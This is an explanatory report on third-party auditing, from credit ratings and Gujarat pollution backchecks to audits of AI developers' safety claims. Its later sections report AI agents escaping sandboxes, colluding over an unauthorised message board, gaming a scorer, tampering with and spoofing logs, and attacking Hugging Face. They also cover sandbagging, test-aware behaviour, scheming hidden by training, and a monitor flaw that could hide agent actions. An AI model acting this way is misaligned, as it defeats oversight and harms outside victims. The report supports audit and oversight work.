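The SEC began registering rating agencies in 2007 under a 2006 law. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules and required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year. The act also exposed agencies to lawsuits over ratings that issuers printed in their offering documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers print them. SEC rules required ratings in some of these documents, so sales of new asset-backed securities stalled until the SEC waived the requirement. Federal and state prosecutors had more success, and in 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle their claims over its mortgage ratings.

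The yearly examinations cover eight topics, including conflicts of interest and whether an agency follows its own methods. But SEC staff (2025) explain that the law forbids the commission to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so an examiner can fault an agency for departing from its model but not for using a bad one. The staff also say that registration is not a "seal of approval".

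Ten credit rating agencies were registered with the SEC at the end of 2024, but the market remains concentrated. The three largest took about 94.7% of the industry's revenue in 2012, according to Carrier Management. A more recent press release from Egan-Jones, a competitor with an interest in criticising this concentration, quoted the SEC's own count of 2.11 million ratings, of which S&P had issued 50% and Moody's 31.7%.

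Rules still create some of the demand for ratings. Insurers commonly use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold, including private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or chosen investors. Small and medium agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, according to insurance regulators' figures cited by SEC staff. Private ratings are especially hard for other investors to rely on, because those investors can't compare the ratings with what later happened to the bonds.

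### Testing products and certifying procedures

Fire insurers paid for much of the early work in product testing. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring for insurers at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year, with their support, he opened a small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers had to pay for fire damage, so they had reason to want strict tests. Demand later came from building codes, shops that feared lawsuits, and federal rules requiring employers to use electrical equipment approved by a recognised laboratory. UL's commercial arm had revenue of about $2.9 billion in 2024.

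Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products, so UL has the same potential conflict of interest as a rating agency. But its results are easier to verify, because another laboratory can buy the same model of heater and see whether it overheats. UL also visits factories unannounced to check that the heaters on the production line match the one it tested.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, in 1996. A certified site must identify how it affects the environment and which laws apply, set targets, measure its progress, audit itself and correct its failings. It must also commit to obeying the law, but the standard sets no limit on emissions.

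Buyers created much of the demand for certification. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates within a few years. ISO counted about 530,000 valid ISO 14001 certificates worldwide at the end of 2022.

A site gets its certificate from a certifier it hires, not from ISO. The certifier audits the site and then returns, usually every year, for a shorter check. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, approves the certifier after examining its procedures and watching some of its auditors at work. The accreditation bodies belong to an international association, long known as the International Accreditation Forum, whose members review one another.

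Sites pay the certifiers that audit them, and certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them. The European Union allows each country only one accreditation body, which must be non-profit, so a certifier normally can't shop around for a lenient one, but a site can still shop around for a lenient certifier.

### Do certified sites comply better?

Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. In a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, certified sites also reduced their emissions more than other sites did. Both studies adjusted statistically for sites choosing whether to seek certification, though such adjustments can miss unrecorded reasons for that choice.

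Evidence from other countries is less encouraging. Blackman (2012) used records of more than 80,000 Mexican facilities and found that plants were more likely to obtain a certificate if the environmental regulator had recently fined them. Certified plants had no better record with the regulator afterwards than similar plants. Barla (2007) followed 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found that certification did not reduce the solids in their wastewater or the amount of water they discharged. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also showed no clear effect on toxic emissions after it began requiring certificates.

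The American sites may have improved because regulators there were more likely to punish violations that a management system could catch, but nobody has tested this properly. Aravind and Christmann (2011) offer another explanation: results depended on how thoroughly a site implemented the standard. This would explain the mixed findings, but it is a problem for buyers, who can't use the certificate to tell careful sites from careless ones.

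### What had to exist before a check was worth reading

| | Financial audit | Credit rating | ISO 14001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared standards | Auditing standards from 1939 | Each agency uses its own methods | One standard since 1996 |
| Records to inspect | Ledgers, bank statements, stock in warehouses | Audited accounts for companies, often unchecked data for mortgages | Procedures, permits, monitoring logs |
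| Liability | To investors since 1933 | Little before 2008, some since | Mostly under the contract with the client |
| Someone who audits the auditors | The PCAOB since 2002 | SEC registration since 2007, yearly examinations since 2010 | Accreditation bodies |

Financial auditing acquired all four, but over about 70 years and mostly after scandals. The order mattered because inspectors need standards to judge against. A PCAOB inspector would have had trouble faulting Price Waterhouse in 1938, because no standard required auditors to visit the warehouse. Anyone who inspects AI evaluators before they agree on standards will have the same trouble. Liability also helped, by giving auditors a reason to be careful, but it had a drawback. When Andersen fell, companies were left with four large firms instead of five, which makes it harder for a regulator to threaten to close another.

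ISO 14001 certification has had a common standard and a chain of accreditation for most of its history, but its certificates are weaker evidence than a UL mark, probably because they cover a site's procedures and not its emissions.

Corporate bond ratings had no common method and, until 2007, no formal overseer, yet investors found them useful for most of a century. Their advantage, which the table leaves out, was that they could be checked, because a default is a clear event and anyone can look up how often bonds with a given grade defaulted. If an agency graded too generously, its record would eventually show it. The mortgage securities of 2006 were too new to have such a record, but the agencies rated them on the same letter scale as corporate bonds.

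## What happens when a firm chooses and pays its own auditor?

S&P's ratings rose once bond issuers paid for them, but the rise alone doesn't show whether the old or the new ratings were more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested auditors' accuracy directly. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at randomly selected factories, then sent a second team to measure the pollution again.

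### An audit that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's environmental audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a research funder's brief. The High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

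On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Each audit team needed four qualified members and had to renew its certificate from the board every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

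*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

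The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board ignored the results. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court refused in 2010 and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives".

### Four changes at half the plants

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. It randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

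In the new scheme, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, using the same methods at the same chimney or wastewater outlet. These repeat readings are called backchecks. Auditors knew how likely a backcheck was, but the colleges gave no warning of their visits.

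The fourth change came in the second year, when auditors' fees began to depend on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

To score an auditor, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck for each pollutant, and divided it by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged these differences for water and for air, and then averaged the two results:

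D = (D<sub>water</sub> + D<sub>air</sub>) / 2

A score of zero means that the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average, and a negative score means that they were too low. A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions change from day to day. Those changes go up as well as down, so they tend to cancel out over many readings, whereas an auditor who habitually reports low numbers will end up with a negative score.

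Checking one reading in five is also a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If a team falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, and each reading had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one false reading would be checked.

### What the backchecks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants in the old scheme, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the auditors' readings for all pollutants with the backchecks, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

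| Share of readings | Old scheme: auditors | Old scheme: backchecks | New scheme: auditors | New scheme: backchecks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the legal limit | 15.5% | 44.3% | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |
| Well below it | 47.8% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 52.1% |

Under the old scheme, auditors reported about a third of the violations that the backchecks found. They recorded almost all the others as readings just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract the board's attention. The pattern was most extreme for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Auditors put 73% of the plants just below the limit and 7% above it, while the backchecks put 19% just below and 59% above.

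The backchecks didn't cluster just below the limit, so the cluster in the auditors' readings wasn't the result of plants cutting their pollution only as far as the law required. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant might have run its pollution controls only on the day of the audit. This may account for some of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain the clustering, and auditors in the new scheme also arranged their visits in advance. Some auditors reported very clean plants as only just compliant, perhaps because it was cheaper to make up a compliant reading than to measure and document a low one.

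The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 28.8% of readings to 5.4%. Auditors in the new scheme still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

The same auditors, with the same training and equipment, reported differently when the plant was no longer their customer, so the new scheme did more than attract more honest auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both schemes. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings in the two schemes over the two years and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme.

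### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, another survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the old scheme, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

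The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them presumably remained above the limit. That the dirtiest plants cut most fits the way the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore faced the greatest risk of punishment if their pollution was reported accurately. Where a regulator rarely punishes anyone, better audits would probably do much less to reduce pollution.

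Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new scheme cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and that the benefits of cleaner air and water were worth about $7,300.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show how well each part would work alone, because every plant in the new scheme got the whole package. The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money without doing better audits. Paying from a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose the auditor, because a lenient auditor would still get more work. Random assignment would remove that incentive, but a plant could still offer a bribe. Backchecks make a bribe more expensive, because an auditor who accepts one risks losing future work. Without random assignment, though, the work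 an auditor gains by being known as lenient could offset that risk.

Accuracy pay is the only part of the new scheme with some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new scheme had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, with no such jump in the old scheme. Something else that changed at the new year could explain this, but only if it affected just the plants in the new scheme.

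The approach also relies on pollution having a true value that a second team can measure cheaply. A backcheck of a company's accounts would take far longer, and a backcheck of a forecast might be impossible. Auditors also need time to understand a complicated client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in fields such as finance. Proposals to assign AI auditors centrally face the same trade-off between rotating auditors often and giving them time to understand the client. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to show how people would adapt, for instance by bribing the colleges.

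### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent, which they did not get until 2015. The reform took effect on 23 January that year, according to 3ie. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

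As of 2019, Gujarat had not introduced the backchecks. Officials were reading the audit reports themselves but had not hired anyone to repeat the measurements at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held up the backchecks. Gujarat therefore has the parts of the reform that make auditors independent but no check on whether they report truthfully, and this partial reform may not work as well as the version that was tested.

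Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but made no changes. Neither had a system of outside auditors to reform.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But under another clause, an auditor's duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company being audited. A company may therefore still be able to choose its auditor in some cases, depending on how officials read the two clauses together. The rules also leave audit fees to later guidelines.

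The National Productivity Council, a government-backed body, will register the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*. The ministry has also begun to let registered private auditors visit plants and verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that environmentalists worry this will leave industry free to do as it likes. Under the same changes, an operating permit stays valid until officials cancel it, so officials will no longer review each plant at renewal and will rely more on inspections and audits.

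### The people on the audit team

Other things besides money influence what an auditor writes down. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 for brands that wanted to know about conditions at their suppliers. Its auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits.

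Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, so the result is unlikely to come from bad factories choosing to pay. Auditors also recorded fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may look only where there were problems last time.

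Audit teams with less training or experience recorded fewer violations, and so did all-male teams. In interviews, auditors explained the last result by saying that most workers in these factories are women, who speak more openly to other women. An honest, independent auditor can therefore still miss many violations if the workers won't talk.

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study had no backchecks, so it can't show which teams were right. A team that records more violations may be more thorough or just stricter about minor problems. A factory might also have improved between audits, although Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and controlled for the number of previous audits.

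A brand can act on these findings cheaply by paying for the audits itself, training auditors better, sending mixed teams and changing the people who visit each factory. Changing auditors is not enough on its own. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could keep a client, but the next firm also wanted to be hired.

### Two certificates that failed

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. It belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

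TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. A factor of 1.09 means the waste was only 9% stronger than it needed to be to stay in place. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Brazilian prosecutors say that another engineering firm, Tractebel, refused to declare the dam stable and that Vale then replaced it with TÜV SÜD. In a May 2018 email obtained by investigators, a TÜV SÜD engineer expected that the dam would fail the assessment and that Vale would press the firm on whether it would sign anyway.

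The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale in 2022, alleging that it had manipulated dam audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023, without a verdict on the allegations. Brazil's comptroller general, however, concluded in 2022 that the stability declarations should have been negative, and fined Vale 86 million reais for obstructing the mining regulator. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the disaster.

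The second failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier unrelated to TÜV SÜD, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

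According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The patient who brought the case argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. The court held that European law did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read such records, but that they had to act if evidence suggested a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

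### Was the auditor biased, or looking in the wrong place?

In both cases the company chose and paid its certifier, but the fee may not explain both failures. If an honest auditor with the same instructions and access would also have missed the problem, the fee probably didn't cause the failure.

More independent auditing would probably have helped at Vale's Brumadinho dam. TÜV SÜD was assessing the right danger and had a worrying figure. If prosecutors are right, another auditor, Tractebel, had similar information and had already refused to sign. Central assignment would have stopped Vale from replacing an auditor that refused, and a second engineering team could have repeated the calculation.

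An auditor drawn at random and paid from a central fund would probably have missed the fraud at PIP too, because it would have checked the same procedures on the same announced visits. Catching the fraud required a wider scope, including tests of finished implants, and better access, including surprise visits and purchase records. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

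The two kinds of cause can also overlap. A certifier that wants to keep its client has little reason to ask for more access than the rules require, so the fee may partly explain why TÜV Rheinland did so little. But a regulator that changes only how auditors are paid will still get narrow audits.

The public record sometimes doesn't show why an audit failed. In 2012, fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of the victims. Short and colleagues note that these were clear violations of the standard, so narrow scope can't explain the failure. The auditors may have been careless or compromised, or the factory may have unlocked its doors for the visit.

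### Doesn't reputation keep auditors honest?

One argument against assigning auditors centrally is that an auditor sells credibility, so one that signs false reports should eventually lose its customers. This should be especially true of large firms with a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues partly agree. They expect auditors to have better incentives in markets with a few large firms than in one like Gujarat's, where dozens of small firms compete on price.

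Some plants in Gujarat apparently paid extra for an auditor whom the regulator trusted. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion article, reports that the more accurate auditors seemed to charge more, although the estimates were imprecise, and that their clients received fewer costly penalties.

Most customers were plants that wanted a clean report, so an auditor could also profit from a reputation for leniency. Large audit firms can be lenient too, as Arthur Andersen was when it approved Enron's accounts, despite having one of the best reputations in accounting. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated audit markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

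An auditor's reputation also depends on someone discovering its mistakes. A default can expose a bad credit rating, but nobody can tell from an old particulate reading that it was false. Backchecks reveal such errors, and a regulator could publish each auditor's accuracy score so that buyers, lenders and neighbours knew whom to trust. But if plants still chose their own auditors, those that wanted a lenient one could use the scores to find it.

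## What can an outside auditor check about an AI developer's safety claims?

Gujarat's backchecks worked because a second team could go to the same chimney and measure the same pollutants. An outsider can check some of an AI developer's safety claims in much the same way, but for others the only evidence may be the company's own records, or tests whose results are hard to interpret.

### Four kinds of claim

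| What the developer claims | Evidence and access an auditor needs | Nearest equivalent of a backcheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | The model itself, including a version without safeguards, and time to try hard | Another team reruns the tests on the same version |
| A safeguard works | The safeguard as it runs in practice, and permission to attack it | Another attack after the developer has made repairs |
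| The company followed its own safety framework | Decision records, test logs and interviews with staff | No real equivalent, though an auditor can compare records from different sources |
| An incident happened as described | Original logs, interviews and details of how the company trained the model | The victim's own logs |

Suppose a developer says that its model can't break into a well-defended network. An evaluator can disprove the claim by getting the model to do it, but failing to do so shows much less, because a more skilled team or more attempts might have succeeded. If a model succeeds once in 200 tries on average, there is a 22% chance that 300 independent tries will all fail, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries can expect five successes.

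The result also depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI therefore wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test setup was designed to support. The evaluator also needs a version of the model without safeguards, because safeguards can make a model refuse questions it is able to answer.

An outsider can check a capability claim by rerunning the developer's tests, which is the closest equivalent to a backcheck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Replication has one advantage over the Gujarat backchecks, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change between visits. However, the outsider still needs the original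 prompts and scoring rules, which may be confidential, and a model's answers vary between runs.

Replication can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran a test, but it won't show whether the test measured the right thing. For example, the Forum asks whether "capture the flag" hacking exercises measure real offensive ability or just skill at puzzles. Replication can also miss a fault in a test setup that both teams use. In 2026 Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, found that a single problem in one test scenario had caused incidents disclosed by several of its customers, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

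An outside auditor can check a safeguard by attacking it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI behaviour, each sent a researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. These are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, as Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the claim that the safeguards now work is still a self-report.

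A safeguard can also pass a test that is too easy. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or change the context over a long conversation.

Checking whether a company followed its own framework is closest to ordinary auditing. If the framework requires certain tests before release, the auditor can look for the results, see who approved the release and ask staff whether the process worked as documented. Because a decision cannot be rerun, the auditor can only compare records that different people made for different purposes, which makes a false account harder to sustain. As with ISO 14001, a company can follow its procedures perfectly even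 when the procedures are weak.

### Four levels of confidence

Evaluators also need a way to tell readers how far to trust a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. In an audit as the paper defines it, an outsider thoroughly checks whether the developer's safety and security claims are true, and also judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor could therefore confirm everything a company says and still conclude that its practices are poor. Both parts of the audit require extensive but well-protected access to confidential information.

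They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. A developer may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. It may change a filter the day after the audit, or connect a safe model to tools that make it dangerous. It may also protect its public product well but poorly guard the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy.

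| Level | Typical access | Length | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Several versions of one system through an API (a channel for sending requests), the model's written reasoning, some internal information | A few weeks to a few months | Hidden capabilities, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
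| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Partial access to the internals of key systems, test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Months at least | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | The internals of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
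| AAL-4, very high assurance | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers actually use. Audits at either level can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who assumes the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government relying on an international agreement.

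Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The latter might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best current practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called these dates uncertain.

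Auditors lack a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power, so they can't rule out a secret training run. They also need test environments that protect the company's secrets without letting the company watch the tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried one such environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The levels grade an audit by its access, length and methods. They don't measure how many problems an audit at each level would catch. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Many of its more than 40 contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or would like to, so they have experience of auditing but also stand to gain from more of it.

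The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report is much narrower. It describes three uses for outsiders: to confirm the developer's own work, to test its claims by different methods, and to supply expertise or extra staff. The last isn't really a check, since a biologist who helps a developer design a test is working as part of its team. The report leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance, and in the arrangements it describes, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look.

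The Forum also suggests that light confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. This would save money, but the evidence that a model is far from a threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests are wrong, a model that needs a thorough assessment may not get one.

### Why test more than the finished model?

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that these tests could miss scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo is a company that tests models for this behaviour.

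A scheming model would escape detection in its final form only if it timed its misbehaviour well enough to keep it hidden and investigators could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Investigators might detect a less capable version from the middle of training, because it might misbehave visibly or reason in ways they could understand.

Training can also remove the warning signs without removing the problem. Suppose a model, halfway through training, writes about tricking its grader in 5% of its tasks. The developer notices and trains it on examples of cleaner reasoning, and the figure falls to 0.1%. Someone who tests only the final model can't tell whether it has stopped trying to trick the grader or has just stopped writing about it. Each correction may be sensible, but a developer that makes one every time it sees a warning sign is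 in effect training the model not to show them.

Apollo proposes three ways for outsiders to examine training:

- Test saved versions from different stages, known as checkpoints. The developer could run the outsider's tests itself, though an outsider with direct access could follow up on odd results.
- Inspect the training data and the tasks for which the model earned rewards. This shows whether the developer accidentally rewarded the model for deception, but it exposes some of the company's most valuable secrets.
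- Review a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response. A company could share this more easily, but nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also admits that developers won't open their training to outsiders who lack expertise, and that outsiders can't gain the expertise without access. It suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much the work is needed, but one recent incident supports its case.

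In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A test of finished products would not have included the prototype. In September, Apollo Research cited the attack in arguing that evaluators need the same access as employees.

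Apollo has since agreed to try this at OpenAI, with six people working there for four months. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that hard tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Pre-release testing can address the claim about hard tests, but the claims about training and internal use require records from inside the company.

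### When a model recognises the test

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 American diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

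The laboratories had measured the emissions correctly. A backcheck in another laboratory would have produced the same low figures, because the car would have detected that test too. The discrepancy emerged in 2014, after researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead an evaluator. A model may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would.

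Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind but never in tests it detects, and it detects 90% of tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of 0.5%. Running ten times as many tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to 5%.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that measured awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it. This is more worrying than the percentages alone, because it suggests that the model's good behaviour in tests comes partly from recognising them.

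The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because people at Volkswagen chose to cheat, whereas a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the AI developer intending or knowing it. An auditor could therefore interview honest staff, read accurate records and still reach the wrong conclusion.

An auditor can make tests more realistic or examine records of how the model behaves in actual use, which is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. The auditor can also read the model's reasoning. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of that reasoning helped it conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about whether anything might make the results misleading,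 which are useful but are still self-reports.

Auditors can rely on a model's written reasoning only as long as it accurately reflects the reasoning the model used. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Interpreting those workings is an unsolved research problem, so white-box access doesn't guarantee a clear result.

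### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In this case, Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

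Two METR researchers and one from Redwood then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined transcripts of the agents' work and found that the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

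OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer, the program that marks the test, accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

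OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's reconstruction of the attack suggests that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Locking away the solutions wouldn't stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer, so the difference matters for preventing another attack.

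The investigators could not rely on the transcripts alone, because 7% of those they examined had been spoofed and did not show what the agent had really done. Records held outside the developer can help check such transcripts. According to SC Media, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents from its own systems. An investigator could compare these with OpenAI's logs. But a victim doesn't always have a record. When Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, it found three cases in which its models had reached real systems, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed.

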